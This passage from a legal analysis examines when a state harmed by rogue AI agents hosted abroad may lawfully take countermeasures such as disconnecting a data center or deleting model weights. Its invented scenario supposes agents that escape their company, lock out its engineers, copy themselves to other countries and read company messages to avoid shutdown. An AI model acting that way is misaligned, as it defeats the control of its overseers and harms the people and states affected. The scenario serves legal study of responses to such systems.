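B may blame the wrong state. Suppose the agents run on chips in State D and only route their traffic through relay servers in A. D's breach would not justify countermeasures against A. If A knew about the relay traffic and ignored it, A may have committed a separate breach of due diligence. But B could then use countermeasures only to make A deal with the relay, and it would have difficulty justifying the shutdown of an unrelated data center with 20,000 chips.

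B may also be right about the state but wrong about who acted within it. Suppose B accuses A's intelligence service of running the agents, when in fact they escaped from the company. The objective test could help B if A knew about the escape and did nothing, because B could then point to a real breach despite having misdescribed it. B's position would still be weaker than it thought, because failing to restrain a company is usually less grave than attacking a neighbour, and A could say that B had demanded the recall of spies and had never asked it to restrain the company. If A did not know about the escape and had no reason to, B has no excuse.

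B might instead be mistaken about the company. If A has committed a wrong, disconnecting a data center is not unlawful merely because its owner is innocent, since Dias accepts that a countermeasure may incidentally affect private property. But disconnecting the wrong data center will not stop the agents, so B would have to show that doing so could still induce A to comply.

The AI system may not have caused the harm. B's payment system might have failed because of a faulty software update on the day the agents entered it. If the agents did nothing that violated B's rights, A had no wrongful activity to stop. More likely, the agents caused part of the damage. If they account for only $4 million of the $40 million that B loses each day, A may still have breached its duty. But a disconnection that costs A $5 million a day would then do more damage than the agents do, and B would find it harder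 to defend as proportionate.

In the AI case, B's easiest mistake may be to overlook reasonable steps that A has already taken. Suppose B sends its evidence on Wednesday and its losses continue on Thursday. B concludes that A has ignored the warning and disconnects the data center. In fact, A has met its duty by ordering the company to stop the agents within hours, but they were already running from copies in other countries. B cannot see this because A and the company hold the orders and logs. Asking A could prevent the mistake, which is one reason the law normally gives the host time to answer. If A negligently ignores B's questions, Article 39 allows a tribunal to take that into account when deciding what B owes.

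### Standards of proof and disclosure

Governments that have described the evidence they require before acting tend to avoid fixed thresholds. The Netherlands said in 2019 that a state needs sufficient certainty about the origin of an operation and the identity of its author. In its view, the burden of proof varies with the seriousness of the breach and the intended countermeasures. Germany requires a sufficient level of confidence. Egan said that states must act reasonably when they gather information and draw conclusions, but that international law does not require absolute certainty.

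These standards guide a government before it acts, but meeting them does not protect B if it turns out to be wrong. A court would also apply its own standard of proof. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice recognized that a victim often cannot obtain direct evidence from territory another state controls, and allowed the victim to rely more freely on inference. The inference still had to leave "no room" for reasonable doubt. B could use that approach to show what A's officials knew, but it would need more than a match between the times of the agents' activity and the failures in its customs network.

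Dias concludes that international law does not require particular types of evidence or oblige states to disclose their evidence. She cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* and the positions of Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Governments want to protect their sources and avoid revealing to an adversary how they detected an operation. However, a UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts. This does not clearly oblige states to publish their evidence, but it gives A a basis for demanding an explanation.

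Secrecy is easier to accept under the strict rule, because B is responsible for its mistakes even if it never publishes its evidence. If the law excused reasonable mistakes, a court would have to see what B had relied on to decide whether its belief was reasonable, and A should not have to accept B's assurance. B can reduce the risk of error by giving A the relevant network addresses and timestamps in confidence, so that A can compare them with the company's logs.

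### What B would owe A

Once B's excuse fails, B faces the ordinary consequences of a wrongful act. It must reconnect the data center at once and, if the circumstances require, assure A that it will not repeat the operation. It must also make full reparation, beginning with restitution. Under Article 35, B must restore the situation that existed before the operation, unless that is impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit. B would have to restore the company's access and remove any software it had left in the network.

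Compensation covers the financial loss that restitution does not repair. B would owe about $50 million for the ten days offline. The company may bear much of this loss, but A can claim on behalf of its nationals if it meets the conditions for doing so. If B had destroyed the chips, it would owe about $800 million to replace them, plus any profits that A could prove the company lost in the meantime. B's own losses of $400 million over the ten days would not reduce the amount it owes, because A was not responsible for them. A could also seek satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology.

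If C had carried out the disconnection for B, C would be responsible to A for its own conduct. C's trust in B's intelligence would be no more of a defence than B's own belief.

A is now the injured state, so it could also take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade obligation to B until B reconnects the data center and pays. The same conditions would apply to A, including proportionality. A would also act at its own risk. If B's disconnection was lawful after all, A's response would be unlawful because B had committed no wrong against it.

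Both governments may therefore believe that they are responding lawfully to the other's breach. At most one of them can be right, but no court has automatic jurisdiction to decide which. If they take the dispute to a tribunal that can bind them, A must suspend its countermeasures once B has reconnected the data center.

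## Demand, notice and urgent action

B could avoid many mistakes by contacting A before acting. Article 52 normally requires B to demand that A comply, give notice of its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, but governments disagree about which of these steps B may skip in an emergency.

### The steps before a countermeasure

Lawyers call the demand a *sommation*, the term the Naulilaa arbitrators used for the warning they required. The International Court of Justice repeated the requirement in the Danube case. According to Dias, a demand needs no special form and has no strict timetable. A diplomatic note would be enough. A public condemnation or an earlier collective protest, such as the UN General Assembly's 2022 resolution against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, might also be enough if it covers the wrongful act.

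B uses the notice to tell A that it has decided to act. The International Law Commission wanted A to have a chance to reconsider, because countermeasures can have serious consequences. B may send the notice shortly after the demand or together with it. Article 52 refers to notice of the decision, not of the method, so B could arguably announce countermeasures without revealing that C can reach the data center's network.

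B must also offer to negotiate, but it does not have to wait for talks to fail. The tribunal in the 1978 air route dispute suggested only that "a genuine effort at resolving the dispute" should accompany countermeasures.

The demand has firmer support in customary law than the other two steps. While the Commission was drafting the Articles, several governments, including Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, rejected a strict duty to give notice and offer negotiations before taking countermeasures. Dias doubts that this part of Article 52 entirely reflects custom. She would let a state act first, even without urgency, if notice would defeat the purpose of the measure and the two sides could still settle the dispute peacefully afterwards.

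### What the urgency exception removes

Article 52(2) allows an injured state to take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights". It makes an exception only to paragraph 1(b), which requires notice and an offer to negotiate. The demand is in paragraph 1(a), so on the text the state must still make it in an emergency.

The Commission had in mind a state that withdraws its money from the injured state's banks before they can freeze it. B's right to take countermeasures is one of the rights that B may preserve. In the AI case, notice might lead the company to move the agents to another data center. The agents might also copy themselves elsewhere if they can read the company's messages. If B had evidence of either risk, it would have a good argument for disconnecting the data center before giving notice.

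The loss of $40 million a day is a weaker argument under the Commission's wording, because A could repay the money later. It would be stronger under the Dutch and Italian positions, which also allow immediate action to prevent further damage.

Past practice suggests that states should make a demand even when they are in a hurry. In the overwhelming majority of recorded incidents, including urgent ones, states made a demand before taking countermeasures. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, then the Commission's special rapporteur, found in 1992 that states had sometimes frozen assets without a demand. But they had done so during open disputes in which the sides had already exchanged accusations, so a further demand would have been unnecessary.

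### National positions on notice

The United Kingdom was an early and prominent dissenter from the notice requirement. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, a speech he gave as Attorney General, Wright (2018) argued that Britain was not always obliged to give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion, because the law could not require a state to expose "highly sensitive capabilities". In 2021 the UK government applied the same reasoning to any countermeasure that depends on covert cyber capabilities, and made clear that a state might omit the demand as well as the notice.

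Other governments have since taken positions of their own, many of which *Countermeasures* reproduces.

| State | Demand to end the breach | Notice of the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2021) | Not required in all circumstances | Not required in all circumstances |
| United States (2021) | Generally required, except when urgent measures are necessary to preserve rights | Not addressed separately |
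| Italy (2021) | May not apply if immediate action is needed | May not apply if immediate action is needed |
| Switzerland (2021) | Exceptions for operations that need an immediate response | Exceptions for operations that need an immediate response |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Not required if it would defeat the purpose | Not required if it would defeat the purpose |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Required | Not required in urgent cases |
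| Austria (2024) | Required | May not apply in urgent cases |

Israel, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark also accept exceptions to notice, but Dias does not count them among the states that have clearly relaxed the demand requirement. Canada wants state practice to define the scope of the notice requirement. Brazil questions whether the Commission's rules on countermeasures are customary law, and has called for more discussion before states rely on them in cyberspace.

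None of these governments insists on notice in every case. They disagree mainly about the demand, which at least five states would waive in exceptional circumstances. Their position makes the rule contested, though Dias thinks it is not enough to change the rule.

### Secrecy and speed against escalation and error

Israel argues for flexibility on notice because cyber disputes move quickly. A state warned of a cyber countermeasure may use the warning to block the operation, whereas a state warned of tariffs can reconsider, and the injured state can still impose them later. Norway would also waive notice if giving it might reveal sensitive methods.

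These are good reasons to omit notice of a planned operation, but weaker reasons to omit the demand, because B can tell A to stop the agents without mentioning any countermeasure. Secrecy could matter if B had discovered a hidden intrusion and the demand would reveal how B found it. In the invented case, though, B's customs system has visibly failed, so B would reveal little by complaining about it.

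Brazil emphasizes the danger of acting too quickly, because attackers can disguise where an operation comes from, and a fast response may hit an innocent party and escalate the dispute. James Crawford, the special rapporteur who completed the Articles, connected the demand to the purpose of countermeasures, which is to induce compliance. A state may not know that it is breaking the law, and a demand may be enough to make it stop.

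Having to act quickly can also prevent a government from establishing that it has a right to respond, because a government with no time to send a message probably has little time to check its evidence. In 2020 the US Defense Department's general counsel said that it is often not apparent, in the time available to counter a threat, that an act is wrongful and attributable to a state, and that countermeasures are then unavailable.

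### When the demand gives the host knowledge

If the agents escaped from a private company, the demand also gives A notice, which matters because a breach of due diligence depends on what A knew or should have known. If A first learns of the agents from B's message, A was not in breach before the message arrived, and without the message B may have no wrongful act to respond to.

The urgency exception does not solve this problem, because it relaxes the procedure only for a state that has already suffered a wrong. The British position does not solve it either, because even if B may lawfully omit the demand, it still needs a breach by A.

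A general condemnation of "AI attacks from A" might satisfy Article 52 without giving A knowledge of these agents. The victim in CCDCOE's air crash scenario makes a more useful request, identifying particular infrastructure and asking for information about specific actors. B should likewise identify the data center and provide network addresses, timestamps and contact details for an official A can call at any hour.

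The formal demand also presupposes a breach, since it calls on A to perform the obligations that follow from one. B's first message to an unsuspecting A is therefore better called a request for help. If A then fails to act within a reasonable time, B should send a second message that accuses A of a breach and demands that A end it. B could try to combine the two messages by stating in the first that it will treat inaction after a certain hour as a breach. A demand needs no particular form, which supports this approach, but a second message would take minutes and avoid a dispute over whether the first counted as a demand.

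B may not need to inform A if A already knew about the agents, but B would act at its own risk if it was wrong about that.

### One hour, one day and one week

Suppose B detects the agents at noon on Monday. This timetable leaves aside whether C may carry out the disconnection for B.

**After one hour**, B has lost about $1.7 million. It has traced the traffic to the data center but does not know who controls the agents. It should send A the technical evidence, ask A to disconnect the data center, and block the traffic on its own network. Unless A already knew or should have known about the agents, or is running them itself, A has committed no breach and B cannot take countermeasures.

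After one day, the losses have reached $40 million, and A has had the evidence for 23 hours. If A's engineers are comparing B's timestamps with the company's logs, B will struggle to show that A has failed to act. If A has not replied, B can reasonably argue that A is in breach, because a disconnection would not be an unreasonable burden. B should now send the formal demand, together with notice of its decision and an offer to negotiate, and perhaps give A a few hours to comply. B could omit the notice and the offer if it had evidence that the agents were about to move.

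**After one week**, B has lost $280 million. If A has still done nothing, its breach is much clearer. But B can no longer cite the original emergency as its reason for not giving notice, since it has had six days to do so. A new development, such as the discovery that the company plans to transfer the agents overnight, could make the matter urgent again. If A proposes talks while leaving the data center online, B may negotiate and take countermeasures at the same time.

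### Automated defensive systems

Some governments want software to respond to intrusions without waiting for a person. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* discusses Mayhem, a prototype that won a US defence research agency's competition in 2016. Its developers designed it to stop intrusions, identify their source and exploit weaknesses in the attacker's network. If a system like this disconnected A's data center on B's behalf, B would need the same legal excuse as if one of its officials had done it.

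Stroppa doubts that such systems can comply with the law of countermeasures because, she argues, they cannot judge whether an act is wrongful, which state is responsible or what response is proportionate. A system might omit notice in an emergency, but B would still have to make a demand first, and someone must assess urgency case by case.

The technical part of this argument is out of date. Stroppa relies on work up to 2023 and maintains that programmers cannot encode qualitative judgement, but current AI models can compare logs, weigh conflicting evidence and draft a demand that cites it. They still make mistakes, for which B would be responsible, and some of the evidence about A's role may not be on any network they can search.

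A very capable system could send A a detailed warning within a second, but due diligence would still require time for A's officials to read it, check it and give an order. If the system disconnected the data center a second after the warning, it would probably have acted before A committed any breach. The warning must also reach someone with authority. OpenAI's notice of the Medicare intrusion went to a general public inbox, and A might reasonably overlook an automated message sent to a similar address.

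Automation is easier to defend if A's government runs the agents itself, because the breach then exists from the start. Dias accepts that in urgent cases a state could act immediately after making its demand, and software could do both. But the system would first have to establish that the agents belonged to A's government and not to a private company in A, and network data alone often won't show this.

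B could safely automate the steps that need no legal excuse. Stroppa thinks autonomous systems may be suitable for retorsion, such as slowing hostile operations or observing them on B's own network. B's system could also block the agents' traffic at its own border and send the evidence to a contact point that A has agreed to staff. Officials would then decide whether to disconnect the data center.

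### When countermeasures must stop

If B has lawfully disconnected the data center, Article 52(3) requires it to suspend the measure once the breach has ended and the dispute is pending before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. If A makes the company remove the agents on Thursday and files a case at the International Court of Justice on Friday, B must reconnect the data center "without undue delay", which allows only the time needed to make the arrangements. B must do so even if it disputes the Court's jurisdiction, because the case is pending from the moment of filing. If the tribunal is created for the dispute, the case is pending only once the tribunal's members are in place, which can take some time.

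The Commission reasoned that a court can protect B with provisional measures, which are orders that apply until it decides the case. In June 2001 the International Court of Justice held that its own provisional measures are binding. Neither Security Council proceedings nor an arbitration between the company and A triggers the suspension. If A refuses to take part in the case or ignores an order, Article 52(4) allows B to resume its countermeasures.

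If the agents are still running and A is doing nothing, filing a case does not by itself oblige B to stop its countermeasures. If it did, A could keep the data center online and use a lawsuit to block B's response. Most states accept this position, although Dias adds that it depends on circumstances such as whether A could exploit delays in the proceedings.

Article 53 requires B to end its countermeasures for good once A has stopped the breach and made reparation. If A removes the agents but refuses to compensate B, and no case is pending, B may continue proportionate countermeasures to obtain payment. Some governments have described a narrower right. The United States said in 2021 that a state must suspend countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased, without mentioning a court case. Denmark would allow them only while the illegal conduct continues. If A has removed the agents and offered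 full compensation but will not apologize, the Commission thought it highly unlikely that B could properly continue countermeasures just to get an apology.

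## Inducing compliance or stopping the harm directly

If A leaves the data center online after B's demand, B's most obvious response is to switch the agents off itself, assuming for now that it has the technical means. Disconnecting them would end losses of $40 million a day, even if A never changed its position. But Article 49(1) lets B take countermeasures only "in order to induce that State to comply" with its obligations to end the wrong and repair the damage. Lawyers disagree about whether B can satisfy this requirement by doing what A should have done.

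The 1978 air route dispute involved a more ordinary kind of inducement. The American order against Air France would have cost France money and so given the French government a reason to let Pan Am land, but it would not by itself have brought Pan Am's passengers to Paris. A disconnection, by contrast, can succeed without any decision by A.

### The narrow and broad readings

On the narrow reading, a countermeasure is a way to pressure a government into complying. B may make it harder for A to refuse, but may not punish A or carry out A's duty in its place. The rule against punishment is partly a reaction to older practice, in which reprisals could serve as sanctions. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes how Arangio-Ruiz and his colleagues on the International Law Commission recast countermeasures in the early 1990s as tools for securing compliance or reparation.

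On the broad reading, an act that brings about the result A owed also counts as inducing compliance. Dias defends this reading, arguing that "to induce" can include obtaining or securing compliance and that several governments used such language when they commented on the Articles. In her view, all countermeasures are coercive, so it makes little difference whether the coercion is direct or indirect. A state that restricts a foreign asset may be putting pressure on the other government, preventing it from using the asset to commit the wrong, or both.

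For example, if A owes B compensation and B withholds a payment due to A, B both puts pressure on A and begins to recover what it is owed. Dias concludes that direct action is arguably permissible, but only if it seeks to induce compliance and meets the other conditions. On her view, even an operation that works must have that purpose.

### What the text and the cases support

The text supports the narrow reading, because it refers to compliance by "that State". A World Trade Organization panel used similar reasoning in 2005, in a dispute over Mexico's tax on soft drinks. *Countermeasures*, the UN's collection of decisions on the subject, reports that the panel observed that the Articles refer to inducing compliance, not enforcing it. But the panel was interpreting an exception in a trade agreement, and had not been asked whether a state may stop a wrong by its own action.

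The Commission's commentary gives some support to both sides. It calls countermeasures "a form of inducement, not punishment", but also describes them as measures taken to "procure cessation and reparation". A disconnection could procure cessation in the ordinary sense of those words. The commentary therefore rules out punishment more clearly than it rules out direct action.

The International Court of Justice came close to answering this question in the Danube case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams together, but Hungary suspended its work in 1989 and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia built a substitute on its own territory and diverted the river in October 1992. Like B, it was acting alone to obtain part of what the other state had failed to deliver. The Court said that a countermeasure must aim to induce compliance, but it did not decide whether the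 diversion met that condition, because it had already found the diversion disproportionate.

Slovakia, which inherited the dispute, also argued that a state may carry out a treaty in the closest available form when its partner refuses to perform. The Court did not decide whether any such principle exists, because the diversion went beyond what the treaty allowed. The judgment therefore neither supports nor refutes the argument for direct action.

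Corfu Channel is less favourable to B. In November 1946 the Royal Navy swept mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent, and Britain defended the operation partly as self-help. The Court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had breached its own duty to warn ships. The Commission cites the judgment in support of the ban on forcible countermeasures, and disconnecting a system remotely is very different from sending warships into another state's waters. But the case shows that a host's wrong does not automatically entitle the victim to remove the danger from the host's territory.

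### Government positions on direct action

Several governments have made statements that fit the broad reading. The cyber law toolkit's page on *Countermeasures* quotes the Netherlands as saying that a state could shut down networks or systems "that another state is using for a cyberattack". Norway would allow an operation that disrupts another state's ability to interfere in an election. Switzerland accepts that a state may sometimes block the foreign computer system that caused an incident. France lists protecting its own interests as an aim alongside inducing compliance. The United Kingdom said in 2022 that countermeasures serve to "stop the offending behaviour".

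Denmark's position is closer to the narrow reading, because it requires an intention to compel the offending state "to change its behaviour". Canada, Costa Rica, Germany and the United States also refer to inducing or causing compliance. None of these five governments rules out stopping the harm directly, but most repeat the general rule without discussing the question. The positions therefore give the broad reading some support but do not settle the matter.

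The Dutch and Norwegian examples also involve systems that a state itself uses. If B switches off a system that A's intelligence service runs, it ends A's own wrongful conduct. In the invented case, A's wrong is its failure to restrain a company. Disconnecting the system would not make A do anything, although B could argue that it ends A's breach because A has nothing left to stop. The Swiss wording helps B more because it does not specify who must be operating the blocked computer.

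### A host that refuses to act

CCDCOE's air crash scenario shows how a victim state might put pressure on a host state without stopping the harm directly. After the host state ignores the victim's requests, a denial-of-service attack floods hundreds of the host's government servers with traffic. Residents can no longer use electronic prescriptions, file tax returns online or buy electronic tickets for public transport. The analysis assumes that the victim state is responsible for the attack, which does not disable the servers behind the crash.

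CCDCOE would accept this attack as a countermeasure only if its sole purpose was to induce the host to comply. The victim would have to stop once the host supplied the requested information. In judging proportionality, CCDCOE also counts the disruption of unrelated services against the victim. The narrow reading has a weakness here, because interrupting prescriptions fits the idea of pressure better than disabling the attackers' servers does, even though it is likely to harm more people who had nothing to do with the original attack.

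The host in this scenario says its domestic law prevents it from interfering with privately owned infrastructure. Domestic law is no excuse, so if A made the same argument, B could treat A as refusing to act rather than unable to act.

B can often satisfy both readings when A refuses. It could disconnect the data center and tell A that it will restore the connection once A has made the company remove the agents. The disconnection would stop the harm and also put pressure on A, which would lose $5 million a day until it complied.

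The two readings lead to different results if B enters the network, deletes the agents and leaves. B has ended the disruption without giving A any continuing reason to act. On the narrow reading, B has no excuse because it has carried out A's duty for it, while on the broad reading B may have a defence if it meets the other conditions. Deletion might harm A less than a disconnection, because the rest of the data center could keep running. It would be odd for the law to prefer the more harmful measure only because it puts more pressure on A.

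### A host that is willing but unable

Suppose A orders the company to stop the agents, but the agents have locked out its engineers and nobody in A can regain control. If A is taking every feasible measure, it is not in breach, so B has no right to take countermeasures on either reading. The law of countermeasures has no equivalent to the right of self-defence that some governments claim against armed groups in a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them.

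A may have committed a breach earlier, for example if its officials knew about the agents for a week and did nothing while the engineers still had access. But pressure cannot make A able to stop the agents now. On the narrow reading, B could press A only for something A can still do, such as paying compensation. The broad reading might allow B to stop the agents in A's place, but this is uncertain if A is now doing everything it can. B would have to argue that ending the harm is part of the reparation A owes for its earlier delay.

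Consent is the better solution. A willing government that cannot stop the agents has good reason to let foreign engineers do it. If A refuses competent help and has no alternative plan, B could argue that accepting help was a feasible measure and that refusing it was a breach. A would then be in much the same position as a host that refuses to act.

### A host that has done everything required

The most difficult case for B is when A has promptly had the data center disconnected, but copies of the agents in other countries continue the attack. B still loses $40 million a day, but A has committed no breach.

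If A has already performed its duty, it has no wrong to end and no damage to repair, so a countermeasure would have nothing to induce. Even on the broad reading, B could not justify a countermeasure, because there is no unperformed duty for B to perform in A's place. B would have to rely on A's continued cooperation, on lawful pressure or, in an extreme case, on necessity.

If A had instead ignored a clear warning for six days before complying, B could still press it for compensation of up to $240 million. But that would not justify disabling a data center that A had already taken offline.

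| Host | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to act | Pressure, including a disconnection that A can end by complying | Pressure, or stopping the agents directly |
| Unable, and committed no breach | No countermeasure | No countermeasure |
| Unable, after an earlier breach | Pressure to take steps that A can still take | Possibly stopping the agents in A's place |
| Has done everything required | No countermeasure | No countermeasure |

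### Acting against a state through a company's property

A may be in breach, but the chips belong to a company. A countermeasure must be directed against the responsible state, and Dias notes that this holds even if a private party did something that would be unlawful for a state. B therefore cannot justify the disconnection as punishment for the company's carelessness.

If the company's conduct is attributable to A, the difficulty largely disappears. Dias accepts that B may then direct its measures at the company's activities or property, because the law treats them as A's. In the invented case, A merely failed to restrain the company, so B needs a different argument. B could argue that its duty to respect A's territory is owed to A, that it has addressed its demand to A, and that A can end the measure by complying. On this view, the disconnection is directed against A, although it affects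 the company first.

The argument is plausible but not certain. The Commission's example of an incidental effect is a company that loses business, or even goes bankrupt, because a state has suspended a trade agreement. Disconnecting a company's own machines affects it much more directly. Dias gives a closer example, in which a state uses a private server for a wrongful operation and the victim's response affects that server, but there the state itself is using the equipment. Denmark says that requiring a countermeasure to target the state "does not necessarily exclude" action against a non-state actor as part of the countermeasure, but does not explain when such action would be allowed.

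### The sweetener awards

A company can complain more effectively if it has rights of its own. Three tribunals considered this problem in claims over Mexico's tax on soft drinks. The tax exempted drinks made with cane sugar, which hurt American-owned producers of high-fructose corn syrup. One of them, Corn Products, claimed that bottlers immediately switched to sugar and that it had to close a plant, according to the decision published by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. Mexico's repeal of the tax took effect in January 2007.

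The producers brought claims under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and Mexico pleaded countermeasures. ICSID's *Award* in the case brought by Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle summarizes Mexico's complaint that the United States had restricted imports of Mexican sugar and then blocked the appointment of panelists to hear the dispute.

The tribunals disagreed about whether such a defence could ever defeat an investor's claim. In Archer Daniels Midland (2007), the majority held that NAFTA gave investors a right to bring proceedings but no substantive rights of their own. A valid countermeasure against the United States could therefore have defeated the companies' claim. Mexico still lost, because the tribunal found that Mexico had not enacted the tax to induce American compliance.

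The Corn Products tribunal took the opposite view in 2008, holding that investors had separate rights. According to IISD, a research institute, the tribunal accepted that a countermeasure may harm a third party's interests but found "no room for a defense" based on wrongdoing by the investor's home state. The tribunal in a similar case brought by Cargill also rejected Mexico's defence in 2009, reasoning that a countermeasure against the United States could not excuse a breach of obligations owed to the investor.

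The disagreement is unlikely to matter if B disconnects a data center in A, because investment treaties usually protect only foreign investments in the territory of the state that takes the measure. It could matter if B puts pressure on A through the company's business in B. Suppose the company sells software through a subsidiary there, and B suspends the subsidiary's licence until A acts. Under the Archer Daniels Midland approach, a valid countermeasure would protect B from the company's claim. Under the other two decisions, B might have to compensate the company even though A would have no valid complaint.

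Two of the three tribunals favoured the investors, but their decisions do not bind later tribunals, and much depends on each treaty's wording. *Revisiting the availability of countermeasures in investment arbitration* also discusses treaties with special provisions that displace the general defence. B should therefore check its investment treaties before acting against the subsidiary.

The Archer Daniels Midland award also shows that a tribunal may question whether a government's stated purpose was its real one. Mexico's tax favoured its own sugar producers over their American competitors. If B's measure similarly helped a domestic rival of the AI company, B would need good evidence that it was trying to change A's conduct. B's case would be stronger if it had promptly demanded that A comply and clearly promised to end the measure once A did.

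### When the hardware, its owner and the system are in different states

States other than the one hosting the chips may be involved. Suppose the 20,000 chips are in A, the company that owns them is incorporated in State D, and the agents have copied themselves to rented servers in State E. If B's operation would breach a duty it owes to any of these states, B must establish a separate breach by each such state.

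A may be in breach because it ignored B's warning. B could have a claim against D if managers there control the agents and D knowingly fails to intervene, but D is not responsible merely because the company is registered there. E may know nothing about the copies until B reports them. At that point, B could take countermeasures against A but not against E.

*Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024) reports that European and Chinese legal experts agreed on this point, using the example of an attack from a hijacked server in another country. So if B breaches a duty to E by deleting the copies there, A's wrong does not excuse the breach, and E could take countermeasures against B.

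The same problem could arise if B sends a shutdown command through the company's control server in D. Even if the command disables only the chips in A, B will have interfered with a computer in D. That may breach a duty to D, depending on the disputed rules on sovereignty. B would be safer using a route that avoids D or asking D for permission.

A disconnection in A may also harm other states without breaching any duty to them. In a July 2001 draft of its commentary, the International Law Commission discussed a state that suspends another state's transit rights. Third states affected cannot complain unless the suspending state had promised them that transit would continue. By the same reasoning, E could not object merely because its businesses lose access to a data center in A.

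E would have a stronger complaint if its government ran its tax system on the same chips. E could then argue that B had interfered with its governmental functions and so breached a duty owed directly to E. Dias suggests that some effects on third parties may be too remote or unforeseeable for the acting state to have caused a breach. B would struggle to make that argument if it could have discovered that E's tax system ran on the chips by checking the data center's customers.

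Germany recognizes this risk and says that a state may use cyber reconnaissance to explore its options and assess possible side effects, if the reconnaissance itself meets the requirements for countermeasures. The Chinese experts quoted by Chen and colleagues also say the injured state should prefer measures with the least incidental impact on other states, or take steps to limit the damage. For B, that could mean disconnecting only the machines that run the agents and leaving E's tax system online.

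## Reversibility and proportionality

Even if B aims at the right state for the right purpose, Articles 49 and 51 limit what it may do. Article 49(2) lets B suspend a duty to A only "for the time being". Under Article 49(3), B must act "as far as possible" in a way that allows it to resume that duty. Article 51 limits how much harm B may do in response to its injury. A disconnection that B can undo with a command fits these limits much better than the destruction of 20,000 chips. Measures between those two, such as locking or deleting the model weights, are harder to judge.

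### Restoring effects and resuming duties

The International Law Commission modelled Article 49(3) on the law of treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must not do anything in the meantime that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force. In its commentary in the UN's *Countermeasures* chapter, the Commission concludes that states should likewise choose reversible countermeasures as far as possible. Countermeasures should restore lawful relations between the two states without creating a situation that nobody can put right, however the other state responds.

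Article 49(3) leaves some doubt about what B must be able to reverse. It refers to performance of "the obligations in question", meaning B's duties to A. If B destroys the chips, it can still go back to respecting A's territory the next day. Read literally, the paragraph would therefore rule out little beyond measures that make a duty impossible to perform, such as destroying a borrowed computer that B had promised to return.

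A countermeasure can also be irreversible without causing harm. Suppose B has agreed to notify A before certain satellite launches and withholds one notice as a countermeasure. The launch may harm nobody, but afterward B can no longer give the advance notice it owed. The Commission uses duties of notification to show why reversibility cannot be an absolute requirement.

The International Law Commission's draft commentary of July 2001 explicitly accepted that a countermeasure may cause irreversible collateral damage, even though the state taking it can resume its underlying duty. The final commentary omits that sentence, but both versions warn that inflicting irreparable damage on the responsible state could amount to punishment. That warning would make little sense if only B's legal duties mattered, so B should assume that it must also consider the practical effects.

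Some permanent loss is still acceptable. Dias gives the example of a state suspending its aviation obligations, which may cost the other side revenue it never recovers. The $5 million that A loses each day during a disconnection is the same kind of loss.

### Reversibility in the Danube case

In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a countermeasure is meant to induce compliance and "must therefore be reversible". The Court did not apply this condition to the diversion of the river.

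One of the dissenting judges, Vereshchetin (1997), did apply the reversibility condition in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin*. He relied on an expert report written a month after the diversion. The experts thought that Czechoslovakia could in principle remove the new structures, except for some underground parts, at a cost of at least 30 percent of the original construction cost. Vereshchetin considered that reversible. On his approach, B could defend a measure that is slow and expensive to undo, but a dissent is weak authority and the majority did not address the point.

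The majority of the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's wrongful act began when it closed the river in October 1992, not when it started work on the substitute dam in November 1991. Czechoslovakia was entitled to do the earlier work because it could still have abandoned the project if the two states had reached an agreement. B may likewise develop software and train engineers while it waits for A's answer. However, Czechoslovakia was building on its own territory. If B placed software inside A's data center, even as preparation, France would regard that as a breach.

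### Six measures compared

B's options differ in what can be restored afterwards, who can restore it and how much this would cost.

| Measure | What can be restored | Who can restore it | Cost and lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting network access | The connection, with chips and data intact | B | Little to reconnect; A loses $5 million for each day offline |
| Suspending cloud accounts | Access to rented servers and stored data | The cloud provider | Little, unless the provider erases data in the meantime |
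| Cutting power | Normal operation, after a restart | Whoever controls the supply | Unsaved work, and possibly some equipment that fails on restart |
| Encrypting the weights and keeping the key | The weights, exactly as they were | Only B | Little if B keeps the key safe; everything if B loses it |
| Deleting the weights | The weights, if a backup exists | The company | Little with a good backup; otherwise a new training run, which would not reproduce the same model |
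| Destroying the chips | Computing capacity, but not the same chips | The company, by buying replacements | $800 million, plus lost business until new chips arrive |

Cutting network access is the easiest measure to defend because B controls it throughout and can end it within minutes of A's compliance. Cutting power is also temporary, but it may affect neighbouring buildings on the same supply, and B may need A's engineers to restart the equipment safely.

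Suspending cloud accounts may not need to be justified as a countermeasure. If the provider is in B and B owes A no duty to keep the service available, the suspension is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. In the invented case, suspension would do little while the agents run on the company's own chips, but it could stop copies on rented servers.

Encryption preserves the weights, but only B can restore the company's access to them. For the company, this would resemble a ransomware attack, with B offering the key in return for A's compliance. A might reasonably doubt that B would hand over the key. B could strengthen its case by giving a second copy to a neutral state, so that an accident or a change of government in B would not make a temporary measure permanent.

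Destroying the chips is at the irreversible end of the scale. Chips can be replaced, but B could not return the destroyed ones if A complied. Destroying them may also be a use of force, which would rule it out as a countermeasure however little damage it did.

### Backups and the last copy

Deleting model weights is unusual because the same act may be trivial or irreparable, depending on whether another copy exists.

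If the company has a backup, it can restore the weights, perhaps within hours. B can then argue that the deletion was reversible, but the company can also restart the dangerous system. The deletion may still be worthwhile, because if restoring the system took three days, B would avoid losses of $120 million and A would have time to act. But B would not have removed the danger, and the agents might already be running from a copy elsewhere.

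If B deletes every copy of the weights, it may end the danger from that system, but it can no longer return them. The company could train a new model from the same data and code, but it would not get the original back. Deletion is easiest to justify when a copy survives, because the weights can then be restored, but that is also when deletion is least likely to solve B's problem.

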